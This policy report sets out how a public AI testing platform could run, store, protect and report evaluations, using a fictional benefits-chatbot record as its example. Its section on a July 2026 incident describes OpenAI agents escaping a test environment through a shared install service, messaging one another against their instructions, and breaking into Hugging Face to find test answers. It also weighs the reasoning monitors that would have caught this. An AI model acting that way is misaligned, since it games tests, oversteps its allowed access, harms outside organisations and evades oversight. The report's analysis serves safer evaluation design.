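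The penalty for refusing the European Commission is more predictable. A developer that withholds access under Article 92 risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €10 billion, that is up to €300 million. The developer can challenge the fine in court, whereas a company that loses a federal contract after declining to cooperate may never learn why.

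A purchasing agency has the simplest remedy, since it can refuse to buy. The benefits agency should put testing rights in its contract, including the right to test every later version, because its bargaining power falls sharply once claimants depend on the chatbot.

### The environment, part by part

With a test harness, a platform doesn't have to write new software for every test. Three public bodies offer free harnesses for somewhat different uses. Inspect, from Britain's AI Security Institute, builds a test from a dataset, a "solver" that controls how the model works on each question, and a scorer. It can also give an agent tools and a workspace. Moonshot, from Singapore's AI Verify Foundation, combines benchmarks with red teaming and connects to finished applications as well as models. Dioptra, from NIST, grew out of research on attacks against machine learning, such as altered images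 that fool a classifier, and tracks each experiment so that others can repeat it. Inspect is the natural choice for agents, Moonshot for the benefits chatbot, and Dioptra for image recognition. A platform could use all three if it recorded their results in the same way.

Testing agents requires an isolated workspace where they can act. For the benefits product, it would contain invented claimants, a copy of the case database and a simulated payment system that sends no real money. Software containers use few computing resources and start in seconds, but they share the core of the host computer's operating system, so a flaw in that core could let an agent escape the container. Virtual machines isolate workspaces more strongly. For a model that is good at hacking, the platform should use separate hardware on a network with no route to the internet.

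The computing capacity a platform needs depends mainly on who hosts the model. If the vendor does, the platform needs only enough to send questions and grade answers. If the platform hosts it, a model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, needs a terabyte of memory for its weights alone. That takes 13 chips with 80 gigabytes each, which in practice means two eight-chip servers. Agent tests also need many workspaces. Running 100 tasks five times each, at two hours per run, takes 1,000 hours in one workspace, or 20 hours with 50 workspaces running at once.

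A secure enclave can help when the developer won't release the weights and the platform won't release the questions. Special hardware encrypts the memory and produces a signed statement of exactly which program is running. Once each party has checked the statement, the developer sends the key to the weights and the platform sends the key to the questions. Only the outputs that both agreed on can leave the enclave. According to Charnock and colleagues, these tools still need to become more efficient for large computations, and all parties have to be online at the same time. For the largest models, testing at the developer's premises may be easier.

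Some tests require a classified facility and cleared staff, because the questions or the answers would help someone build a weapon. Levi and colleagues advise developers to have cleared staff ready, since an engineer without clearance can't enter the room to fix a broken connection. Clearances take time, and Rosen and O'Brien propose a reserve of experts who already hold them and whom the government could call in during an emergency. A platform can also reduce the number of cleared staff it needs by having uncleared engineers build and debug the test harness with harmless questions, which cleared staff then replace with the real ones.

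A small country doesn't have to own all this.

| Part | What it could rent or share | What it should keep |
|---|---|---|
| Harness | Free software from other governments | Engineers who can adapt and check it |
| Agent workspaces | Cloud computing, for ordinary products | The power to shut a test down at once |
| Computing capacity | Chips by the hour, or the vendor's own servers | Control of the questions and results |
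| Secure enclave | Rented hardware, or one shared with neighbours | Its own keys and the right to inspect the program |
| Classified facility | An ally's, under a security agreement | A few cleared staff |
| Test designers | Foreign experts in cyber and chemistry | Experts in its own laws and languages |

Renting commercial cloud capacity works best for testing applications such as the benefits chatbot. A country that wants to test the most capable models with their safeguards off would do better to join an ally's tests than to put those models on a commercial cloud.

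### The July 2026 incident

In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped an environment the company had built to contain them and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI staff were measuring the models' hacking ability with reduced safeguards, as testers normally do to find its upper limit.

Hugging Face published the first account, *Security incident disclosure* (2026), dated 16 July. It reported an intrusion run "end to end" by an autonomous AI agent system, with unauthorised access to some internal datasets and credentials. The company found no evidence of tampering with its public models. On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that its own models were responsible. OpenAI published a longer explanation, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), in August, and METR and Redwood Research, a safety research group, published a separate investigation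 the same day.

The agents were trying to cheat on a cybersecurity test by looking for the answers on other people's computers. They got out of the test environment through a shared service that it used to install software. They also used that service to leave messages for one another, although they were supposed to work separately. OpenAI had tested the environment's isolation beforehand. When it rebuilt the service on 8 July after an outage, agents found a new way onto the internet the same day.

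Designers should assume that any service inside the environment may fail, and make sure that no single failure opens a route to the outside. The platform can copy the necessary software into each workspace before the test starts and then disconnect the workspace. Parallel runs should share nothing, partly for safety and partly because if agents swap answers, the runs are no longer independent trials. If a task needs the web, testers can supply a saved copy of the relevant pages.

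The design of the test contributed too. It had 898 tasks, including 198 (22%) that no OpenAI model had ever solved. These 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed in their messages during the incident. Confirming that a person can solve each task, limiting an agent's effort and giving it credit for reporting that it is stuck would be a better remedy than removing every unsolved task, which would make the test easier and saturate it sooner.

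OpenAI also had software that monitors a model's reasoning for signs of misconduct, but was not running it on these tests. OpenAI estimates that the software would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. That estimate is for the version deployed by late August, after the company had studied the incident closely, so the July version might have done worse. Even so, live monitoring looks like the cheapest improvement available. It is also another reason for a platform to ask for deeper access, because staff can't monitor reasoning that the developer hides from them.

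Restoring the normal safeguards would reduce the danger. In a later test, OpenAI found that models were over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure when they ran with ChatGPT's usual software and instructions. But a test with those safeguards may no longer show the worst the model can do. Controls outside the model, such as blocked connections and a monitor that can halt the run, limit what the agent can reach without making it refuse the task.

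People missed warnings as well. In late May, one OpenAI team saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet, but the leaders who handled the outage in July didn't know how significant this was. Agents were running commands on Hugging Face's servers by 11 July. An alert at OpenAI led to an investigation on 19 July, and the company connected the two events the next day. For the most severe alerts, OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false.

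A public platform needs a similar rule, with a named person on duty who can stop a test without asking the developer or a minister. That person should also be required to warn any outside organisation that the test may have affected, without waiting for the investigation to finish. The developer and the platform should agree beforehand who pays for any damage. CAISSI can't treat this as a problem for companies alone, because it also tests models with their safeguards removed.

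A letter to Meta from the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) cites August news reports that a Meta model had also hacked another company during testing, and warns about the risks of using unreleased models internally. The model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face break-in was an internal research model that OpenAI never planned to release, so a 30-day window before release would not have covered it.

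### Who may use the platform

NIST's AITE is open to individuals as well as organisations, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*. This broad eligibility is fair, but it doesn't help those who never get a turn to use the programme.

A platform with three teams that each take ten working days per test can complete 75 tests in a year of 250 working days. If 100 products arrive, it ends the year with 25 waiting, or four months' work. NIST's first-come, first-served rule works while there are few submissions. A busier platform should give priority to products on which an agency has a decision pending, then to those that could do the most harm, and use the date of arrival only to break ties. It should also publish waiting times and let each developer have only one product in the queue at once, so that a large company can't fill it with variants.

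Fees can discourage frivolous submissions and pay for extra teams, but a flat fee that a large developer wouldn't notice might keep a start-up out. Under the EU's AI Act, small firms can generally use regulatory sandboxes free of charge, apart from exceptional costs. A testing platform could similarly charge large developers the full cost and small ones little or nothing. Each developer should pay before the test, and the fee shouldn't depend on whether the product passes. Small firms may need an engineer's help even more than a discount, since connecting a product to an unfamiliar test harness can take a small team weeks.

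Academic researchers usually want to check a method. They need a model to remain available after its developer replaces it, which Charnock and colleagues consider important for independent replication. The platform could set aside a few days a month for them to work with older models and retired questions, which cost less to protect. Researchers who want to work with current secret questions should do so inside the platform's environment.

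A European company might send a model to NIST, a civilian agency, for a test on genome images. Ropes & Gray doubt that it would be as comfortable submitting one to the NSA, an American intelligence agency, for a classified evaluation, and its own government might object. Foreign testers also face restrictions. The Brennan Center (2026) noted that the June measures included a ban on foreigners using Fable 5. A similar ban could interrupt a test being run by an allied institute or by the platform's own foreign staff. Agreements with foreign partners should therefore settle in advance which licences their staff will need.

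People who test models without an invitation run legal risks. A researcher who tries to get past a chatbot's safeguards may break its terms of service and lose the account. Computer crime law is a more serious worry in the United States, where Executive Order 14409 directs prosecutors to prioritise cases that involve using AI to access a computer without authorisation. Since 2022, the Justice Department's policy has been not to bring charges over good-faith security research, but testing a hiring tool for racial bias may not count as security research.

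The platform can reduce these risks through its participation agreement. Developers would promise not to sue testers or close their accounts if the testers stay within a written scope, avoid real people's data and report dangerous flaws privately before publishing. Such a promise binds only the companies that sign it. Hugging Face had not consented when OpenAI's agents entered its systems, and no agreement between a tester and a developer could have authorized the agents to do so.

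## How test evidence is stored

A developer can change or withdraw a model after a test, and the evidence record may then be the only way to check the result. Most published results include too little information for such a check. For *Every Eval Ever*, Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026) collected more than 200,000 results from leaderboards, papers and test logs, and could not tell which platform had served the model in 98% of cases. They also cite an older case in which Meta's LLaMA 65B scored 63.7 on MMLU, a general-knowledge benchmark, in one report and 48.8 in another. According to IBM Research's *Bringing a common language to AI evaluation*, it took a lengthy investigation to trace the gap to different test harnesses.

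### A minimum record, with a fictional example

The last column below is a fictional record of a test of the benefits chatbot. The products, companies and people in it are invented.

| Field | What staff store | Fictional entry |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Record number, pending decision, pass mark, earlier attempts | BA-2027-0142; purchase by the benefits agency; final run, first attempt. Pass mark, set 3 May: lower end of the 95% interval at least 86% |
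| Model | Exact identifier, version and host | Heron 4, build 2027-03-18, served by Skylark Cloud |
| System configuration | Product version, system prompt, documents, filters, tools | ClaimGuide 3.2; prompt 14; benefit rules of 6 April 2027; filters on; no access to payments |
| Test | Version, and a copy of every question | Eligibility test 2.1.0; 180 questions |
| Settings | Temperature (randomness), reasoning effort, number of runs, harness version | Temperature 0.2; vendor's default effort; five runs; harness 5.2 |
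| Random seeds | Each seed, or a note that there is none | Question order: 41827. Model: host accepts no seed |
| Transcripts | All inputs, outputs, tool calls and errors | 900 conversations; file hash 7c1e…b04d |
| Grader | Person or model, version, marking rules | Two staff members, rubric 2.0; a third settled 11 disagreements |
| Scores | Every mark, the average and its uncertainty | 812 of 900 correct (90.2%); 95% interval 86.5% to 94.0%; 150 questions right in all five runs |
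| Deviations | Each departure from the plan, and its effect | Question 117: answer key used last year's income limit. Re-marked. Score before correction: 89.7% (85.8% to 93.5%) |
| Staff and dates | Who did each step, and when | Run: A. Lindqvist, 12 May. Key check: M. Osei, 13 May. Scoring: R. Patel, 14 May |
| Signatures | Digital signatures of the tester and a reviewer | A. Lindqvist and R. Patel, 17 May |

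Staff should store the questions themselves, because the procedure for selecting them may not pick the same ones again. Batzner and colleagues reran some public benchmarks from HELM, a Stanford testing framework, and compared each answer with the official records. On one benchmark, the same procedure selected different examples because the software that prepared the data had changed the order of the rows.

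Full transcripts can reveal faults that scores don't show. On a reasoning benchmark in the same comparison, the official answers from the Pythia models were blank and scored zero. The rerun produced real answers, though they scored low. The blank answers look like a fault in how the models were served, but someone with only the official scores would have blamed the models.

A random seed makes the order of the questions repeatable, but a hosted model's answers can still vary, even at a temperature of zero, partly because the host processes requests in batches. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science advises testers to record the exact version of the test code and to label each run as debugging, development or final. Without these labels, staff could later mistake a practice run that scored well by chance for the final one. If an AI model grades the answers,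 staff also need its logs.

### Protecting the record from alteration

A cryptographic hash is a short string calculated from a file. The common SHA-256 method produces 64 characters for a file of any size, and changing one comma in the file produces a completely different string. But a person who alters the file can also calculate a new hash, so the platform needs an outside party to confirm when the original hash existed. A time-stamping service does this by signing the hash together with the date and time. The service receives only the hash, so the test questions stay secret.

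The platform then enters each hash in an append-only log, where staff can add entries but not change old ones. Every entry contains the hash of the entry before it, so altering an old entry breaks all the later links. Staff with full control of the log could still rebuild all of it. To guard against this, the platform can send the latest hash to another institute every day. A chain-of-custody record also lists everyone who held the file, when they received it and whether its hash matched at each handover.

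Staff should time-stamp the questions, answer key and pass mark before the run, the transcripts as soon as it ends, and the scores when they calculate them.

Suppose that in November a rival vendor challenges the purchase in the fictional record. The correction to question 117 raised the lower end of the interval from 85.8% to 86.5%, just past the pass mark of 86%. The rival alleges that staff changed the answer key to get the chatbot through, and that someone improved its answers when the file moved to the archive. The platform can respond with four pieces of evidence:

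- The time stamp of 3 May covers the pass mark, so nobody lowered it later.
- The archived transcripts still match the hash from 12 May, so nobody has rewritten the answers since.
- Osei reported the error on 13 May, a day before Patel calculated any score.
- The access log shows that Osei had not opened the transcripts before reporting it.

Both sides can settle the remaining question, whether the correction was right, by reading the income limit in force. The platform should also have re-marked the rival's answers to question 117.

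None of these methods can detect a false record created before the first time stamp. A tester could run the test twice, delete the worse result and seal the better one. The harness should therefore seal each run automatically. The vendor's server records provide another check, since two runs would leave 1,800 requests instead of 900. Signature methods can also become less secure over time, so a platform that keeps records for ten years or more should time-stamp them again before the original method becomes weak.

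### When a hosted model changes or disappears

A host can update a model, compress it or change its configuration without changing its name. Testers should therefore request a dated version instead of a general name such as "latest", and save the identifiers that the host attaches to each response. Inspect, the British institute's harness, began logging the host's request identifiers by default in October and can now keep response headers as well, according to its *Changelog* (2026).

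Staff can also check for changes to a hosted AI system with a small set of questions that need not stay secret. They ask 50 questions several times before the test to learn how much the answers normally vary, then repeat them at the start and end of the run and every week afterwards. If an update changes the result on 4% of questions, a set of 50 has about an 87% chance of including at least one affected question. A single changed answer may be ordinary variation, so staff should treat it as a reason to question the host rather than as proof of an update.

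If the model changes during a run, staff should store the answers from before and after the change separately, record the deviation and restart the run. If the model changes after the run, the result still applies to the old version, but the platform should mark it as superseded.

Withdrawal is harder to deal with because, even with a complete record, staff can only re-mark the stored answers and can't ask the model a new question. When Anthropic took Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline in June, anyone halfway through a test would have had to stop. The participation agreement should therefore require the developer to keep the tested version in working order until the period for appeals ends. The developer could also give the platform a hash of the model's weights, so that staff could later check whether a restored copy was the same file. If the developer goes out of business, the platform should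 label the result as no longer repeatable.

### Three machine-readable formats

Inspect logs, the Every Eval Ever schema and OSCAL, a language for security compliance, hold different parts of the evidence.

An Inspect log records one run in detail, including the task, model, settings, scores and every question and answer. The file format is at version 2, and the software reached version 0.3.287 on 31 October 2026. Inspect's *Log Files* describes two file types, a readable text file and a compressed one about an eighth of the size, which matters because a log can run to several gigabytes. A user can extract the configuration from a log and rerun the test with it. Other software can read these logs, including an analysis tool from the research organisation Transluce.

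Inspect's default settings do not record quite enough for a public platform. They save the raw exchange with the model only for the first few calls and for errors, so staff should switch on full logging for final runs. The version of Inspect also matters, because until a fix on 25 October, logged inputs and outputs could change if an agent later edited a message. Another fix on 28 October stopped agents' commands from bypassing the transcript.

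When someone corrects a score, Inspect keeps the original score and records the editor's name and reason. This documents honest corrections well. But the history is in the same file as the scores, and editors type in the name themselves, so a dishonest editor could replace both the scores and the history. The platform still needs hashes and timestamps from outside the file.

Every Eval Ever is better suited to exchanging results between laboratories. Its records have blocks for the source, model, configuration and results, with an optional file of individual answers. It also stores what a score means, including whether lower is better. That would help readers of NIST's AITE results, and it prevents some subtler mistakes, such as comparing scores calculated in different units. Batzner and colleagues calculated Llama-2-7B's perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, as 5.47 per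 token (a word or part of a word) and 8.79 per word from identical predictions.

The EvalEval Coalition, a group of research institutions, launched the project in February 2026, and it now holds about 230,000 results. Contributors cannot delete or silently overwrite a record, but they can add a correction or retraction. The format is still unsettled. A July review summary of version 0.2.2 listed 79 open comments, including some about what an evaluation's identifier should refer to. A February copy of the schema on Hugging Face has only six required fields, so a record can be valid without the temperature or the name of the harness. A public platform would have to require more fields and add signatures and custody, which none of the blocks covers.

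NIST's Open Security Controls Assessment Language (OSCAL) is a set of linked models for security requirements, the measures that meet them, and an assessor's plan and results (Iorga and Nguyen, 2025, *Charting the Course for NIST OSCAL*). Users can write the same content in three file formats and convert between them without losing data. OSCAL is good at tracing a requirement to the test that checked it, but it was not designed for thousands of chatbot conversations. The latest release, version 1.2.3, is a maintenance update (NIST, *OSCAL Blog Posts*). A workshop in September discussed using OSCAL outside security, for voting technology and accessibility.

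Of the three, OSCAL has the most official support. Iorga and Nguyen list the Australian and Singaporean governments, Google and Amazon Web Services among its supporters. MeriTalk reported that the Department of Veterans Affairs was the first US agency to submit a security plan in the format. Adoption has still been slow. FedRAMP, the US programme that certifies cloud services for government use, proposed requiring machine-readable packages from companies with its older type of certification. Most commenters had deep concerns about the complexity, and nearly all wanted more time. FedRAMP's *Initial Outcome from RFC-0024 Rev5 Machine-Readable Packages* (2026) therefore limited the full requirement to the highest security class, starting in May 2027 for new applicants.

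A new platform can avoid much of this trouble by keeping the harness log as the original and generating the other formats from it. The log contains the transcripts, which staff can't recover from a summary. Free software already converts Inspect logs to Every Eval Ever, and an OSCAL file would need only the record number, the result and the hash.

### What the law requires companies to keep

The European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) treats the documents that explain how a company built and tested a high-risk system differently from the logs that the system generates in use. Test evidence belongs with the documents, because Annex IV requires the technical documentation to include test logs and all test reports, dated and signed by the people responsible.

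| What to keep | Who keeps it | How long |
|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation, including test logs and signed reports (Articles 11 and 18, Annex IV) | Provider | Ten years after the system goes on sale or into service |
| Automatic logs of the system in use (Articles 12 and 19) | Provider, if it controls them | At least six months |
| The same automatic logs (Article 26) | Organisation using the system, if it controls them | At least six months |

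A company that applied the six-month minimum for automatically generated logs to its test logs could delete them too early and breach the ten-year duty to keep documentation. That duty also covers quality-management documents, decisions by notified bodies and the declaration of conformity (Mishcon de Reya's *Article 18 Documentation Keeping*). It starts alongside the other duties, in December 2027 for Annex III uses and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products under Annex I, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Article 18*. Other laws, particularly those on personal data, can change the six-month minimum (Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*).

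These duties fall on companies, so the platform needs its own retention rule. It should keep each test record at least as long as the provider must, because otherwise an authority would have only the company's copy and nothing to compare it with. For a test run a year before the product went on sale, that means at least 11 years.

FedRAMP's rules for its newer type of certification limit how old evidence can be. FedRAMP (2026) requires a cloud company to apply with a package that the company has verified within the previous seven days. An independent assessor can refresh an older assessment by reviewing what has changed since, unless the assessment is more than nine months old. A testing platform needs to set both the date until which it keeps a record and a much earlier date after which agencies should stop using that record for new decisions.

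### Who may read the evidence

Transcripts let others check a test result, but they may contain a vendor's system prompt, a claimant's medical history, instructions for making a toxin, or test questions that are kept secret. Removing all of this would leave little to check, and releasing it could harm people or invalidate the test.

The usual compromise is to give each party a different level of access. The benefits agency would get the whole record except personal details. The vendor would get its scores and a description of each type of error, but not the secret questions (unless it hosted the model and so received them during the test). In a dispute, an independent expert could read the disputed questions at the platform's office, and the platform would retire any it had to disclose. Only cleared staff would see hazardous answers, and everyone else would see a hash and a short description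 instead. The reporting rules determine what the public gets.

If personal data remains in the test questions, a request to delete it may conflict with a log that nobody can change. The platform can avoid this by putting only hashes in the log and encrypting each transcript with its own key. Staff can then delete the transcript and its key, and the log will still show that a record existed. They should add a random string to each file before hashing it. Otherwise, someone could guess a short answer, hash the guess and check for a match.

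The U.S. Senate's Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act would give companies much more control. It would limit access to the company and the testing centre, let the company decide what is confidential, and exempt that material from the Freedom of Information Act. The director could share "aggregated, deidentified information" with other agencies and the public. Companies might submit more with this protection, but the bill gives nobody the power to reject an unreasonable claim of secrecy. Aggregation would not help the benefits agency, because the average for a single chatbot is the same as that chatbot's score. The bill also does not specify whether the protection covers transcripts that the centre itself produces from a company's model.

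The EU AI Act leaves more to the authorities. Under Article 78, they must respect trade secrets, request only data that is strictly necessary, protect it, and delete it when they no longer need it. A platform could combine the two approaches. Companies could mark material as confidential if they gave a reason and an expiry date for each mark, and named agencies could still read the material under the same duty of secrecy.

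The Congressional Research Service's warning about attackers also applies to stored evidence, and the threat includes AI agents as well as spies. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July were looking for test answers, which a platform's evidence store also contains. The test environment should therefore be able to send files to the store but never read from it. Hazardous transcripts should be kept on a separate, disconnected system, and opening them should require two people. Staff should also open logs from outside in an isolated environment. Until late October, Inspect could load files and models named in a log when someone edited the log or recalculated its scores.

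Each of these precautions increases the risk that the platform's operator will lose access to the evidence. The operator should keep spare keys in a second place and, at least once a year, have someone who did not run the original test restore an old record and recalculate its score.

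## How results are reported

A testing platform has to produce several reports from the same evidence record because readers want different amounts of detail. In the fictional ClaimGuide case, the chatbot's vendor wants to read as many of the 900 recorded test conversations as possible, while the benefits agency's purchasing manager prefers a two-page report.

### Four reports from one record

| Report | Who gets it, and when | Minimum content |
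|---|---|---|
| Technical report | The developer, in draft, before anyone publishes a result | Exact version and settings; scores and uncertainty for each type of question; kinds of error; checks on the graders; departures from the plan |
| Decision report | The authority, before it decides | The decision and pass mark; the result; each severe failure; what the test left out; disagreements among testers; expiry date |
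| Public summary | Everyone, after the developer has replied | Product, version and test date; purpose and method; main result and a comparison; who paid; what the platform withheld and why |
| Urgent notice | The developer, the authority and anyone at risk, the same day | The fault; versions affected; how sure the testers are; what to do now; whom to call |

For the technical report, a platform can borrow most of the checklist in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, which McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) developed with 23 experts. The checklist is meant for developers reporting chemical and biological benchmarks, but much of it suits any benchmark. It covers the number and type of questions, a sample question with the model's response, the safeguards active during the test, the number of runs, and a human baseline or a reason for not having one. Omitting such details can mislead readers. For example,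 OpenAI changed the ProtocolQA benchmark from multiple-choice to open-ended questions, which made it harder and more realistic. Anyone who compared new scores with old ones without knowing this would underrate the model.

STREAM's items on interpretation belong in the decision report, including what evidence would overturn the conclusion, whether the testers settled this in advance, how long they had to interpret the results before release, and where they disagreed. STREAM assesses only the reporting, so a report could satisfy every item and still describe a bad test.

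Staff should send the urgent notice without waiting for the others. Suppose that during the test ClaimGuide shows one invented claimant another's address. Staff should try to reproduce the fault, but send the notice that day even if they can't. The agency needs to know that it should disconnect the chatbot from its case files. Only the people who will repair the fault need the exact steps that cause it.

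### Pass marks, grades, rankings and narratives

A pass/fail result is easy to act on, but it doesn't show how close the system was to the pass mark. The lower end of ClaimGuide's interval cleared the 86% mark only after staff corrected one answer key. An agency that saw only "pass" would not know that.

A graded scale gives more detail but has more cut-offs. If an A starts at 90%, ClaimGuide gets an A for 90.2% and a rival gets a B for 89.8%, even though ClaimGuide's interval is 7.5 points wide. Grades that combine several measures can be worse, since good scores on some measures may offset a dangerous fault on another. The platform should let one severe failure cap the whole grade.

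A leaderboard puts some model first even if every model did badly. NIST's first AITE results covered only one model, so a ranking would have put it at the top of the genome test, where it did worse than random guessing. NIST's planned leaderboard should group models that a test can't reliably tell apart, instead of ranking them by differences of a tenth of a point.

Evaluators can use a narrative finding to explain doubts that don't fit into a score. In May 2026, for instance, METR (2026) judged that an Anthropic risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because of the sample size and framing of a survey the report relied on.

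But accurate wording can also mislead. Anthropic's public risk report of August acknowledged a significant speed-up from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version put the central estimate just below two and added that the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. In Anthropic's defence, the private version also said the estimate was more likely to be too high than too low. Even so, giving a number with a range would have avoided the disagreement.

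The decision report should give the verdict, the score with its interval, and a short explanation. The public summary can be shorter but should give the same main figure.

### How long a result holds

Every result needs an expiry date and a list of events that end its validity sooner. The expiry date covers gradual changes that nobody reports, such as new ways of getting round safeguards. The main events that trigger a retest are a new version of the system, new tools, a new use and a serious incident.

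The date of the tested model matters more than the date of the report. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) was published on 5 November but covered models as of 15 July. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from those models was low, though it thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. A reader in November could not assume that newer models were equally safe. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covers four developers, gives its assessment window, 16 February to 16 March, at the top.

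Some developers want a result to also cover later models. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic argued that its assessment of Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 also applied to future models within a specified scope. This saves testers from repeating the whole assessment after a trivial update, but someone other than the developer should check that the new model is within the scope.

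Where testing is voluntary, a trigger for retesting may also achieve nothing, because the developer can refuse. *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) reported in September 2026 that Anthropic had declined to submit its latest model to Britain's AI Security Institute. An expiry date works even when the developer refuses a retest, because the old result still lapses.

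Suppose that ClaimGuide's result of May 2027 is valid for 12 months, and that the model behind it, Heron 4, changes three times in that year:

| Date | Change to Heron 4 | What staff retest | What they can reuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 August 2027 | The host compresses the model to save money | The eligibility test, with five runs | The test design, pass mark and staff baseline |
| 15 November 2027 | The model gains tools, and the vendor lets ClaimGuide file claims | Filing tasks, safeguards, and a sample of eligibility questions | The August eligibility result, if the sample reveals no change |
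| 21 February 2028 | The developer retrains the model and calls it Heron 4.1 | The whole battery, with new questions | The test design, pass mark and staff baseline |

In August, the compressed model scores 86.9%, with an interval from about 83% to 91%. The lower end is now well below 86%. The pass mark applies to the product that claimants will use, so this matters even though the interval overlaps with May's and the vendor can argue that the update did no harm. The agency can ask the host for the old build or have staff check the answers until the vendor has fixed the problem.

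The November change alters the product's purpose, so the agency has to reconsider the purchase as well as the score. A chatbot that explains a rule wrongly may mislead a claimant, while one that files claims can also submit false information in the claimant's name.

The two partial retests should not extend the original expiry date, or the vendor could keep an old result valid indefinitely with small updates. The full retest in February starts a new 12-month period, but if new benefit rules take effect in April 2028, the result stops covering any answer that depends on them.

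This is a lot of testing for one chatbot, so the agency's contract could limit the vendor to two updates a year, apart from urgent security fixes.

### What the public may see

In 2026, the US government kept its testing rules secret, its testing centre stopped publishing results, and Anthropic withheld much of the evidence behind METR's assessment of the company.

The secret rules are in the framework the White House completed in August. In early September, Hale (2026) reported in *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework* that the non-profit Protect Democracy had sued over it. The government then released 132 pages of records, but in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, Marcus (2026) found very little in them. The administration later withheld the key documents.

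Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, notes that large companies had read the rules while most open-source developers had not. The security case for keeping the rules secret is weak, because attackers might learn something from the test questions but would learn little from the deadline for submitting a model or the procedure for challenging a decision.

The testing centre, now called CAISSI, used to publish reports on how safely certain AI systems performed. ABC News reported that Congress began asking in August why it had stopped, and contrasted the centre with the US road safety agency, which crash-tests cars and publishes the data. The comparison works well for a benefits chatbot but less well for a hacking test, since detailed results could help an attacker choose a model. CAISSI could still publish which models it has tested, when, and whether the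 developer has fixed any serious fault.

METR's case is harder to judge. Anthropic gave METR extensive internal data, including benchmark scores for unreleased models, and let it interview staff. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) found that the company was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR also estimated, with substantial uncertainty, that most of the acceleration came from using AI in the research. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) gives the range for the speed-up as roughly 1.3 to 3 times.

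METR could publish its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Under their agreement, METR could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted evidence. It published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they concealed.

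Anthropic's reason was that the information could accelerate other AI developers. This is a serious argument, because publishing the details of a dangerous speed-up could help rivals copy it. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) adds that some safety information could help malicious actors. It proposes instead to give evaluators deep access and have them publish evidence and reasoned conclusions.

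The accountability case for publishing evidence is that outsiders will generally have to trust evaluators not to lie, but should be able to form their own views on difficult scientific questions (Cotra, 2026, *Evidence about risk should be transparent*). Cotra also argues that publication helps companies copy one another's safety practices, brings in scientists who gain less from rapid progress, and makes incompetent or overly friendly evaluators easier to spot. Cotra works at METR, and this last argument applies to METR's own assessment. METR acknowledges that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so readers can't check whether METR chose the right one.

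On 27 November, a House of Commons committee asked Anthropic for the unredacted report. White (2026) refused on the company's behalf on 4 December, in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, but accepted that the redactions made METR's work hard to verify. The committee's chair, Liam Byrne (2026), replied the same day, under the same title, that this reasoning reinforced concerns about companies putting competition before public safety, and asked for a confidential copy by 11 December.

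Byrne's request seems reasonable. The same information can be both dangerous to release and commercially valuable, and a company has an interest in withholding valuable information by calling it dangerous. Someone other than the company should therefore review the redactions, even if the public never sees the redacted material.

An outside reviewer can check whether redactions are justified by comparing the full and public versions of a report. METR (2025) did so for Anthropic's report on sabotage risk and found the redactions justified on balance. McCaslin and colleagues recommend that a developer give sensitive details to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, and print that body's statement in the report. A platform could also put an expiry date on each redaction, since data about a company's progress in 2026 will probably be worth much less to its rivals by 2028.

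Each additional reader of a report gives thieves another target. METR's *Updates* describes two security incidents at METR in 2026. In one, attackers stole a key for using public models. In the other, they probed METR's systems, though METR believes they reached nothing sensitive. The platform could limit this risk by having a committee or reviewer read the most sensitive pages at its office instead of receiving a copy.

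### Replies, corrections and appeals

A developer should see a draft before publication because it may spot a mistake, such as a wrong setting, but it may also try to negotiate the conclusion. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review by Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. It made no redactions, and its feedback led to minor changes that did not affect the conclusions. We know this because the reviewers disclosed it, but a veto could have kept the whole review, including that disclosure, from the public.

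A public platform should let the developer respond to a report but not veto it. Ten working days would be enough time to respond to most reports. The developer could point out errors, request redactions with reasons, and add a reply of about a page, which the platform would publish unedited. The platform should keep each draft and list any changes it made at the developer's request.

If staff find an error after publication, they should issue a new version and keep the old one available with a warning. NIST's road map for AITE already has a change log for this purpose. Staff must also tell everyone who received the old report whether the correction affects their decision. Suppose they discover in July that another of ClaimGuide's answer keys was wrong, and the corrected lower end is 85.9%. The average has hardly changed, but the product no longer passes, and the agency needs to know that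 before it signs a contract.

Vendors, their rivals and people affected by a product should all be able to appeal a result. They would need to identify a specific fault, such as testing the wrong version or asking an unfair question. Someone who did not run the test should first recalculate the score from the stored evidence. If that does not settle the matter, an outside panel can examine the method.

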